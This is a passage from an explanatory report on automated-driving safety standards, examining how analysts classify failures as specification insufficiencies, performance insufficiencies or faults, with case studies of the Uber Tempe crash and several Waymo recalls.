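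Abrecht and colleagues add that the network might mistake the new sign for another that also requires stopping. The car would then stop, so the gap in training would not lead to hazardous behaviour. If that were the only possible mistake, ISO's definitions would not count the gap as an insufficiency.

### Wrong labels and a bug in the training software

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, a 2022 paper on safety arguments for trained models, calls a wrong label a "labeling fault". It defines the probability of this fault as the chance that a randomly chosen label in the dataset differs from the one people would expect, given the model's purpose. It pessimistically assumes that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so if tests show one failure in 10,000 cases and one label in 1,000 is wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as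 11 in 10,000. Engineers also use rates for random hardware faults, but labelling mistakes, like systematic faults, happen during development.

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) divides labelling errors into random and systematic ones. Neural networks can learn well despite random errors, but they are more likely to learn wrong patterns from systematic ones. In the paper, "systematic" means the errors follow a pattern, as when every labeller leaves out cyclists. In ISO 26262, it means the cause was introduced during development. A labeller's random slip would therefore be systematic in the ISO sense if it counted as a fault.

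Abrecht and colleagues write that bad labels may introduce "systematic errors" into a model, yet they treat poor labelling as a source of functional insufficiencies. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also classify learning problems under SOTIF. They analyse a motorway assistant that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Its perception software may wrongly classify the car as within its ODD, causing the assistant to switch on where the driver still needs to steer. They trace this hazard to a possible "latent learning problem" without assuming any hardware or software fault.

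Not everyone makes this distinction. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends failure mode and effects analysis to AI. This long-established method lists how each part of a system can fail. The paper lists label noise and missing data as causes of failure alongside timeouts and changes to software interfaces.

Interviews with practitioners suggest that wrong labels belong to more than one kind of failure. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and identifies 18 recurring types of annotation error. It attributes wrong class labels to ambiguous class boundaries, tired annotators and poor validation. Ambiguous boundaries are gaps in the labelling rules. One interviewee, for example, recalled uncertainty about whether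 a pedestrian on a scooter was relevant. Tired annotators, however, may mislabel objects even when the rules are clear.

Analysts may also classify a bug in the training software differently, depending on whether they see the software or only the trained network. For example, a script that resizes images might, through a coding error, shift every labelled box ten pixels to the left. The script does not do what its programmers specified, so it has a systematic fault. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers datasets in one clause and confidence in training frameworks and tools in another, so the bug and a wrong label would come up in different parts of the work. But a network trained on the shifted boxes will output slightly wrong positions for people. An engineer who receives only the network will find that its accuracy is limited and may record a performance insufficiency.

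### A sensor covered in ice

In its entry on fallback, ISO gives an example in which leaving the ODD or "a sensor blocked by ice" can lead to hazardous behaviour that the driver must respond to. A fallback can follow a failure, a detected functional insufficiency or potentially hazardous behaviour, and ISO does not specify which of these the blocked sensor is.

Ice on a sensor may itself take a car outside its ODD, although the wording suggests that these are separate events. A note to ISO's definition of the ODD includes the condition of the driving system itself, with "perception sensing capabilities" among the examples. If the ODD requires a working view of the road, a car with an iced camera has left it, even if the car has not moved. ISO's overview of causes also leaves the classification open, since it lists the effects of weather under both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

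Ice on a camera lens could count as a fault, because it is an abnormal condition that can stop the camera from working. It could also count as a triggering condition that activates the camera's inability to see through ice. The second description fits ISO 21448 better if the camera is undamaged and works again after the ice melts. However, if the ice formed because a heater broke, the cause is a hardware fault.

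*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* describes leaving the ODD as a safety-critical functional insufficiency. This stretches ISO's terms, since an insufficiency is a weakness and leaving the ODD is an event. The weakness would be the car's failure to detect that it has left the ODD or to respond safely. The motorway assistant in the Qualcomm study has this kind of weakness.

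Conrad and Schildbach's original ODD extended down to −20 °C, and they listed snow and ice as triggering conditions. They then raised the minimum temperature to +4 °C to exclude icy roads. This change puts most icy roads outside the ODD but leaves the planner the same, so an analyst could classify the same slide on the same ice as a triggered insufficiency before the change and as an exit from the ODD afterwards.

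### The planner's faults and insufficiencies

Conrad and Schildbach explain how they distinguish faults from insufficiencies. Their planner uses a numerical solver, which searches for the best path and returns a code that describes how the search ended. If the code is wrong, for example because it reports a solution the solver has not found, they call this a software fault and leave it to functional safety. If the code correctly reports that the solver found no path because of numerical problems, such as rounding errors, they call this a functional insufficiency.

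They reach this second classification by elimination. Hardware and software faults are outside their scope, so they conclude that any remaining failure to find a path must come from unpredictable numerical problems. They know of no specific triggering condition, and both of ISO's definitions require one, so this is strictly only a potential insufficiency.

The planner must also produce a path within 30 milliseconds, but the calculation may take longer if an obstacle appears suddenly. Many software engineers would call a missed deadline a bug because it violates a requirement. Conrad and Schildbach treat it as a functional insufficiency because nobody can guarantee that this kind of solver will always finish in time.

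### Cause and effect

Like the two engineers, some of these analysts may be classifying a cause and others its effect. An engineer decides on a short range, which then becomes a property of the detector. When a label is wrong, an analyst can classify the labeller's mistake, the resulting dataset, the network trained on it or the car's behaviour.

The vocabulary makes this worse. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that "failure", "error" and "fault" do not have consistent meanings across standards and domains. The paper adopts definitions from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary for systems and software engineering, in which an error can be a human action with an incorrect result and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. In ISO 26262, the fault comes first and causes the error. Two analysts could therefore agree about what happened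 but use each word for a different part of it. One using the software vocabulary could say that the tired labeller's error put a fault into the dataset, while one using ISO 26262 would look for a fault first and call the network's wrong output the error.

Analysts also differ in how much they know about a system's internals. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* uses public reports and videos of road tests, and classifies wrong outputs, such as missed objects, instead of the insufficiencies behind them. It explains that finding root causes would require detailed information about all the internal hardware and software, and that the two kinds of insufficiency are too diverse to classify comprehensively. An outsider who watches a car fail to detect a deer cannot tell whether the developers forgot to consider deer, collected too few pictures of them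 or chose a camera that performs poorly at dusk.

### Which document is the specification?

Abrecht and colleagues distinguish a system's required, specified and implemented behaviour. A mismatch between required and specified behaviour suggests a specification insufficiency, while a mismatch between specified and implemented behaviour suggests a performance insufficiency or a fault. Most analysts could probably accept this, but they disagree about whether a dataset is part of the specified or the implemented behaviour.

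*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) rejects the first option: "A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification." One of its reasons is that a trained model is "correct by construction" with respect to its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so fitting the data well does not verify that the model does what people need. On this view, a dataset without deer does not by itself show that the specification is inadequate, and an analyst has to look at the written requirements.

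UL's classification of the missing animal can hold despite this objection, because UL attributes the gap in the data to an insufficient specification. But that reasoning would not apply if the developers had specified deer and the staff who collected the pictures had not found any, even though the dataset and the car's behaviour would be the same in both cases.

The loss function, which sets the penalties in training, raises a similar problem. Abrecht and colleagues grant that it can be seen as a partial specification of intended behaviour. For safety, it should penalise a network more for mistaking a person for the road than for mistaking a bus for a truck. But developers may also have to change the loss function to make training work at all. They may then be adjusting the specification to suit what they can build, rather than building to the specification as engineers usually do.

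Two networks can also reach the same loss and still have different weaknesses, a problem machine learning researchers call "underspecification". Suppose developers train two networks on the same data and only one misses deer. The data cannot fully explain the misses, which points to a performance insufficiency. But the data and the loss function also did not rule out the worse network, so an analyst who counts them as a specification can argue that the specification was incomplete.

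### Limits that the developers knew about

In an article about autonomous vehicles, UL places "misbehaviors without fault" outside ISO 26262 and gives the example of an AI model that works "as designed" but makes a wrong prediction. Werling and colleagues would object that nobody intends a detector to miss a pedestrian. Whether a miss is part of the design seems to depend on what the developers knew. "As designed" means little more than "as built" if they never tested the detector in low sun, but if they measured how often it misses people in those conditions and accepted the rate, the design allows for those misses.

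Whether developers knew about a problem should not affect which kind of insufficiency it is, because ISO 21448 allows both kinds to be known or unknown. In practice, that knowledge can change the documents analysts use to classify the failure. Developers who know that ice is a problem can exclude it from the ODD, require a heated sensor or write down an acceptable error rate. The car then has a requirement to meet or miss, so the same failure may be classified differently.

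### Three tests and where they conflict

Analysts rarely state a rule for choosing a class, but their arguments rely on three tests:

- **Conformity:** Did the element meet its requirement? If it did and the car was still dangerous, the specification was insufficient. If it did not, the element has a performance insufficiency or a fault.
- **Remedy:** What would fix the problem? A new requirement or a narrower ODD points to the specification, a better sensor or network points to performance, and repairing damage or correcting a mistake points to a fault.
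- **Foresight:** Could engineers have written the missing requirement beforehand? If so, its absence is a specification insufficiency. If not, the failure reflects a limit of what the technology can do.

Much of the argument about whether insufficiencies are systematic faults rests on the conformity test. ISO uses something like the remedy test when it separates functional insufficiencies from faults on the grounds that the two need different measures. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) argues that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", and that the demand for a complete specification must therefore be relaxed for functions that depend on it. The foresight test follows from this argument, since it would be odd to blame a specification for omitting something that nobody could have written.

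However, *Risk Management Core* says that missing knowledge of the required behaviour can cause specification insufficiencies. On that view, a gap in the specification counts as an insufficiency even if nobody could have foreseen it. This is closer to ISO's definition, which depends on what the specification contributes to, not on whether its writers could have done better.

The table applies the tests to the four disputed cases and to the planner's missed deadline. Wrong labels and the software bug have separate rows. Each row adds some assumptions, because the tests are inconclusive without them.

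| Case | Conformity | Remedy | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector reaches the 60 metres its requirement demands, but the car needs 80 | Specification | Specification (lower speed) or performance (better sensor) | Specification |
| The requirement is "detect animals", and the data contain no deer | Performance | Specification (avoid roads with deer) or performance (retrain with deer) | Specification |
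| The labelling rules do not mention scooters | Specification | Specification | Depends on when the developers wrote the rules |
| A tired labeller breaks a clear rule | Fault | Fault | Not the specification |
| A script shifts every labelled box | Fault | Fault | Not the specification |
| Ice covers a camera that its supplier never promised would work in ice | Specification | Specification (temperature limit) or performance (heated cover) | Specification |
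| The planner misses its 30-millisecond deadline | Performance or fault | Specification (more time) or performance (faster solver) | Not the specification |

The tests give the most consistent results for clear mistakes. The script and the tired labeller both broke an existing rule, and the remedy is to correct the mistake and retrain the network. But the results are consistent only when the tests are applied to the mistake itself. An engineer who applies the conformity test to the finished network without knowing about the script will still conclude that the network does not perform well enough.

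In the deer case, conformity and foresight lead to different classifications. The detector had to find animals and missed one, so it did not perform as required, which suggests a performance insufficiency. But everyone knows that deer cross roads, and the developers could have required pictures of them, which suggests a specification insufficiency. The remedy test does not settle the question, because adding pictures of deer improves the detector's performance but also completes the specification, if the dataset counts as a specification. Conrad and Schildbach chose a different remedy for large animals, limiting their system to motorways with game fences. This changes the ODD but not the system's ability to deal with animals.

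Electric scooters show that the result of the foresight test depends on when the labelling rules were written. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw these scooters, that many datasets do not include them, and that a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A team that wrote its rules before the scooters existed could not have mentioned them, so the specification would not be at fault under the foresight test. It would be at fault if the team wrote the same rules today. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues said more generally that annotators cannot have explicit guidelines for unknown scenarios.

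For the missed deadline, the authors' remedy conflicts with the other two tests. The planner violated an existing requirement, so neither conformity nor foresight indicates a specification insufficiency. But Conrad and Schildbach made the planner keep the first 200 milliseconds of its previous path instead of speeding up the solver. This gives the planner up to 180 milliseconds to calculate the rest, so it no longer has to meet the old deadline every time, which suggests that the deadline was stricter than necessary. This part of the planner has no learned component, so the conflict cannot be due to machine learning.

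The remedy test also has a weakness, because its result depends on what engineers can buy. Suppose no affordable sensor can detect objects 80 metres away, so the manufacturer's only remedy is to lower the car's top speed. The short range then looks like a specification insufficiency. If a supplier releases an affordable sensor with a longer range a year later, the same short range looks like a performance insufficiency, although the car has not changed.

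### Do independent analysts agree?

There appears to be no published study of how often independent analysts assign the same failure to the same kind of insufficiency. Saeeda and colleagues do report a measure of agreement, but it concerns how two researchers coded the interview transcripts. Their figure is a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

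where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement would matter because the analysts would be choosing between only two classes. If two analysts each called half of 100 failures specification insufficiencies and the other half performance insufficiencies, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agreed on 80, kappa would be only 0.6. A useful study would also need to give both analysts the same requirements, labelling rules and description of the ODD, because otherwise a low kappa might only mean that they had read different documents.

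## What do field records and investigations show about the two kinds?

Companies that test automated vehicles on public roads in California must report disengagements to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles every year. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, which either the test driver or the system can initiate. Researchers have used these reports to compare how often faults and functional insufficiencies occur in real driving. Nobody appears to have used them to separate specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies.

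### Counting causes in California

*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* classifies more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. It counts a disengagement as a fault if the company clearly stated that there was a hardware, software or other systematic fault. It excludes cases where the system correctly gave up control without any hazardous situation. Among the rest, insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did.

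The ratio depends on how companies describe their problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the reports are often ambiguous. If a company writes that its car failed to detect a cyclist, without mentioning that a coding error caused it, a reader will probably count the failure as an insufficiency. If the reports contained 500 apparent insufficiencies and 100 faults, but bugs had caused 100 of the 500, the true numbers would be 400 and 200, and the ratio would be two to one instead of five to one.

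The researchers also watched 32 videos of road tests, just over ten hours in total, with cars from nine brands. Many of the videos show the car's display, so a viewer can compare the street with the system's representation of it. They found 71 driving scenarios with output insufficiencies and judged that 62 of these could have led to a collision or another hazardous situation if the driver had not intervened or other people had behaved differently. They ruled out faults because the cars showed no fault warnings, but an undetected bug, such as one that empties a list of pedestrians, would not produce a warning. They note that companies made some of the videos and may have chosen favourable drives.

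The study sorts output insufficiencies into 16 types.

| Category | Number of types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | Missed object, "ghost" object, wrong map, wrongly predicted trajectory |
| Motion plan | 3 | Unsafe path, path that other people would not expect |
| Traffic rule | 2 | Misread sign, failure to give way |
| ODD | 3 | Wrong classification of the weather, road or traffic |

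World-model and motion-plan problems were the most common in both the reports and the videos. The researchers identified insufficiencies by comparing the system's output with the true scene, the traffic rules or human intuition. They could not compare it with the company's specification, so their categories cannot be sorted into ISO's two kinds. For example, a failure to give way could come from a missing rule or a wrong prediction of what another driver would do.

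The researchers could trace one cause more closely in a simulation, where they ran three driving systems on their own computers. When the graphics processor was overloaded, it sometimes dropped a video frame and a system missed one or more objects, which was a performance insufficiency. Some results are hard to interpret because openpilot, a system meant for highways, accounted for 17 of the 23 missed objects. The researchers tested it at a city crossroads, which the manufacturer's ODD would not normally require it to handle.

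The researchers criticise earlier work for mixing faults with functional insufficiencies. In 2018, Banerjee and colleagues had linked most disengagements to perception and decision software based on machine learning. That result identifies the part of the system involved, but not whether the cause was a fault or an insufficiency. A trained detector can miss a pedestrian because of a bug in the code that runs it or because of what it learned.

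More recent work has not filled this gap. *The Safety Shell* (2023) calls functional insufficiencies the dominant cause of test disengagements, but cites an existing analysis for this. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) uses the dates of disengagements at four companies to study how often they occur. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo drove about 30,000 miles per disengagement in 2020 and about 60,000 in 2023. Waymo could have achieved this by correcting bugs, improving its sensors or rewriting its requirements, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

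### The Tempe crash

Accident investigators can examine a single event in much more detail. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system developed by Uber hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's data. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

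The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then several times as one or the other, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It predicted that she would be in the car's way and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

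A short calculation shows that the range of the sensors was not the problem. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration *a* of 7 m/s², which could build up at a rate *j* of at most 5 m/s³. From a speed *v*, a car with these limits needs a distance of

*d* = *v*<sup>2</sup>/(2*a*) + *va*/(2*j*) − *a*<sup>3</sup>/(24*j*<sup>2</sup>)

to stop. At 19.9 m/s (44.6 mph), that is about 42 metres. The woman was about 107 metres away when the radar detected her, but only about 22 metres away when the system recognised the emergency.

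Even then, the system did not brake immediately, because Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber was concerned about hard braking for false alarms. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

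Both kinds of insufficiency fit this crash. The table lists four weaknesses and what changed after the crash.

| Weakness | Change after the crash | Class that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| The system kept changing its classification of the woman | In Uber's simulation, newer software classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact | Performance insufficiency |
| The design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks | The software can predict such a crossing | Specification insufficiency |
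| Each change of class discarded the object's history | The software keeps the history | Specification insufficiency |
| The system suppressed emergency braking, and did not brake hard merely to soften an impact | Uber removed the delay and allowed such braking | Specification insufficiency |

The omission of people crossing away from crosswalks is a specification insufficiency, even if the term covers only omissions that the specification's writers could have foreseen. Uber trained its operators to look out for such people, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely.

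The classification problem is harder to separate from the design. The NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalking. On this account, a specification insufficiency caused the poor performance. But according to the same report, if the software had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement. A more stable classifier might therefore have made up for the gap in the design. The unstable classifier would also have been less dangerous if the system had been designed to keep the history of her movement.

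The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a system they are supposed to supervise. Weak monitoring of the operator can also count as a functional insufficiency. Uber had a camera pointing at its operators but checked the recordings infrequently. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, which removed a backup that might have compensated for the Uber system's errors.

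### A utility pole in Phoenix

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo recalled the software and map used in 672 vehicles. It gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

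Waymo wrote that such a collision required four conditions. The pole had to be within the boundaries of the road, with no hard road edge mapped between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score", which presumably estimates how serious hitting an object would be. The pole had to be in the car's intended path, and there had to be no other object nearby that the car would avoid.

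In ISO's terms, pulling over near the pole is part of the triggering condition. The incomplete map and the low score are weaknesses in two elements, and the car would have avoided the pole if either had been different. If both are functional insufficiencies, they are multiple-point insufficiencies. Waymo changed both by updating the software to respond better to poles and adding the missing edges to the map.

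It is less clear which kind of insufficiency the score represents. It was a specification insufficiency if engineers wrote a rule that gave poles a low score, or a performance insufficiency if a trained model underestimated the danger. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, describes the update as correcting an error in the software, so the cause may also have been an ordinary bug.

It is also unclear whether the road edge missing from the map was a systematic fault or an insufficient specification, because the filing does not include Waymo's map specifications or their dates. Waymo wrote that the update would ensure that the map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles. If those specifications already required a road edge there, the old map did not conform to them, and the omission looks more like a systematic fault. If Waymo added the requirement after the crash, the specification had been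 incomplete.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

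If a car recognises a closed lane but enters it to avoid something less dangerous, its priorities are wrong, which suggests a specification insufficiency. Failing to recognise the closure is more naturally described as a performance insufficiency, although the developers may also have failed to specify or collect enough examples of closures. Waymo wrote that the cars in Phoenix had not recognised the signs, but did not say how many of the seven cars in California had each problem.

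The remedy does not show which kind of insufficiency was involved, because Waymo changed several things together. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures more reliably, so the cars depend less on recognising them from the road.

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but the problem recurred. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo had updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo then recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles and kept them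 off freeways while it worked on another remedy. The first remedy may not have improved recognition or priorities enough, or the later incidents may have had a different cause.

### School buses

In another recall, a change to one part of the software exposed a weakness in another. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but sometimes drove on while these signals were still active. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its software already had features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After this change, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved on.

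Waymo corrected the behaviour so that the car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. This fix suggests that the original priorities were an insufficient specification, which did no harm of this kind until the predictions changed. But if the car was not actually blocking anyone, the new prediction method also performed badly. A programmer might call the whole problem a regression, a bug that an update introduces into something that used to work, and classify it as a systematic fault.

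The same behaviour later occurred for a different reason. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after Waymo installed the remedy. The car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a question about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The immediate cause was a human mistake, but an analyst could also ask why the car needed help to recognise the signals and why the design let one wrong answer override them.

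According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, and most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Classifying these incidents only by what the car did would put the faulty priorities and the assistant's mistake in the same category.

### Causes that companies do not report

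The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in its filing about the utility pole and left the field blank in its filings about construction zones and school buses. The defect descriptions contain some explanation, but Waymo chose what to include.

The field is also blank in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which concerns a Waymo car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in April 2026. The car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but did not stop. Since it detected the water, the weakness seems to lie in the specified response. However, the car may have been unable to judge the depth, which would be a performance insufficiency. As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped operating its cars at times and places with a higher risk of such floods. That restriction makes sense in either case, so it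 does not help identify the cause.

The regulator's categories don't separate the two kinds either, because they are too broad. In a letter acknowledging the recall over construction zones, NHTSA (2026) lists the affected component as self-driving software. That category could include a coding error, a trained detector and a badly chosen priority.

Some recalls do not concern one identifiable defect. Koopman and Widen describe at least 14 collisions between cars with driving automation and emergency vehicles, which caused 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed what the crashes had in common, namely that the system did not adequately enforce its ODD or keep drivers attentive. This counts as one recall, although the sensors, software and drivers may have contributed differently to each crash.

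## What depends on the classification?

A regulator can process a recall without knowing whether a requirement was missing or a detector performed poorly, as NHTSA did with Waymo's recall, but the engineers fixing the car usually need to know. For example, a better camera does little for a car that already detects floodwater but has no rule for stopping in front of it.

### Remedies

Clause 8 of ISO 21448 groups remedies by what engineers do: modify the system, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or deal with foreseeable misuse. Its headings do not distinguish specification insufficiencies from performance insufficiencies, so engineers have to match each remedy to its cause themselves. The table matches them for the emergency braking system that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun.

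| Remedy | In the low-sun case | Insufficiency it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a requirement | Demand detection at 50 metres with the sun behind the pedestrian | Specification |
| Restrict the ODD | Keep the function off when the sun is low ahead | Either |
| Improve the sensor | Fit a camera that copes better with strong contrast | Performance |
| Retrain the detector | Add pictures of people against the sun | Performance, or specification if the data count as one |
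| Add redundancy | Fit a radar that can trigger the brake by itself | Performance |

Engineers who mistake a performance insufficiency for a gap in the requirements may tighten the requirements without improving the detector. Mistaking a gap in the requirements for a performance insufficiency can be worse. In the Tempe crash, a better radar would have helped little because the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

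Restricting the ODD can work for either kind of insufficiency because it keeps the car away from the triggering condition. A driverless car that stays parked while the sun is low cannot hit a pedestrian it would fail to detect in that light. But if engineers switch off an emergency brake in low sun, the pedestrian is no safer, since the driver then has no automatic brake at all. This restriction makes more sense when the hazard is unneeded braking.

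Werling and colleagues allow engineers three responses to a hazardous behaviour: accept the risk if it is small, change the product definition (which includes the ODD), or write a top-level safety requirement. Changing the definition usually reduces risk the most, but it can make the target stricter. A common target for automated driving is a "positive risk balance", meaning that using the system leads to less harm on average than human driving. Human drivers have fewer accidents in easy conditions, so a system that operates only in those conditions has to beat a lower accident rate.

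Clause 8 also has a section on updating the specification and design after such changes, so even fitting a new camera to correct a performance insufficiency leads to new text in the specification.

### What tests can find

Verification checks whether a product meets its requirements, and validation checks whether meeting them makes the product safe. Suppose the detector must find 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres in low sun. Engineers can film several thousand people in such light and count the misses, so verification can expose a performance insufficiency. If no requirement covers low sun, engineers have no reason to plan that test, and the detector may pass every test they do plan.

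A gap in a component's requirements is easier to find than one in the vehicle's. If a detector has to recognise people at 40 metres and does so, it passes verification, even if the car needs 50 metres to stop. Testing the whole car against the requirement not to hit pedestrians will reveal the problem. Werling and colleagues make this a separate step, which they call safety validation. After verifying that the components do what the safety concept demands, they simulate whether the concept as a whole satisfies the top-level requirements. But if a top-level requirement is missing, as in their pothole example, there is no higher requirement to test against, so engineers can find the gap only by analysing hazards or observing real traffic.

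Scenario lists help to catch cases that a designer has missed but other people have already thought of. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Its examples of road users and events include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, animals, debris and shopping carts. A manufacturer working through these examples would come across the first case, which Uber's design left out. The manufacturer must also generate its own scenarios for foreseeable critical situations that the regulation does not list.

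Tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, show how a specification can limit what verification finds. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers put this object in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the end of a ramp, and the car has to stop. If it fails to stop, its performance is inadequate. But if the manufacturer chose a standing child one metre tall, the car could pass and still fail to detect a toddler sitting on the floor. The Commission also requires the system to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, and the approval authority can ask for additional tests, though someone there would still have to think of testing with a sitting toddler.

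ISO 21448 therefore has separate clauses on evaluating known scenarios, evaluating unknown ones and monitoring the function in operation. Long drives on public roads can reveal scenarios that nobody listed, but they are inefficient for measuring a known weakness, such as one involving pedestrians in low sun, because the car may encounter few such cases in a month of driving.

### What engineers can count

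Engineers can estimate a miss rate from a sample, as Werling and colleagues did with 1,000 pedestrian encounters, but they have no comparable sample of missing requirements. The number of missing requirements is also not well defined, because one team might record low sun as one omission while another might count dark coats, bicycles and wet roads in low sun as three.

The effect on a risk estimate can be large. For short-lived scenarios, Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of injuries as

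*λ*<sub>injury</sub> = *λ*<sub>s</sub> × *p*<sub>b</sub> × *p*<sub>c</sub> × *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *λ*<sub>s</sub> is how often the scenario occurs, *p*<sub>b</sub> is the probability that the car then behaves hazardously, *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that this leads to a collision and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the collision injures someone. In one of their examples, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, which the automated system has to beat.

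Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian in its path once in 1,000 hours and fails to brake with probability 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, the result of the three-sensor calculation. If half of these failures lead to a collision and a fifth of the collisions cause a severe or fatal injury, the rate is 1.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, less than 1% of the human figure. Now suppose nobody wrote a requirement for people lying on the road, and the car never brakes for them, so *p*<sub>b</sub> is 1. Even if the car encounters such a person only once in a million hours, the rate is 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour with the other figures unchanged, which is two thirds of the human figure and about 90 times the risk from the much more common upright pedestrian. Engineers who never thought of people lying on the road would leave this term out, and their estimate of the total risk would be far too low.

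Road driving can limit the combined risk without counting the omissions. If a fleet drives *n* hours without a severe or fatal injury, engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, provided conditions stay the same. To show a rate below 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour, they would need 20 million hours without such an injury, which would take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running 22 hours a day about two and a half years. Proving safety by driving alone takes a large fleet and many years, a problem Werling and colleagues call the "Approval Trap". They get around it by measuring components separately and simulating the rest, but this requires a list of scenarios to simulate. They know of no method that is sure to find every hazard, and recommend combining systematic analysis with field data.

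### A method for finding missing requirements

*Risk Management Core*, a paper by researchers from two German research institutions and the suppliers Bosch and ZF, criticizes ISO 21448 for not referring to any method for specification insufficiencies. The standard's table of contents gives this criticism some support. Clause 5 has a section on performance insufficiencies and countermeasures, but none with a matching title for specifications. The sections on potential insufficiencies in Clause 7 cover planning algorithms, sensors, actuators and misuse.

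However, the standard has an annex of about 30 pages on analysing scenarios and systems, which can reveal missing requirements. One established technique is system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers look for unsafe control actions and derive constraints to prevent them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe it as widely adopted for hazards with and without faults. The criticism is therefore more convincing if it means that ISO offers no procedure specifically for specifications, rather than no help at all.

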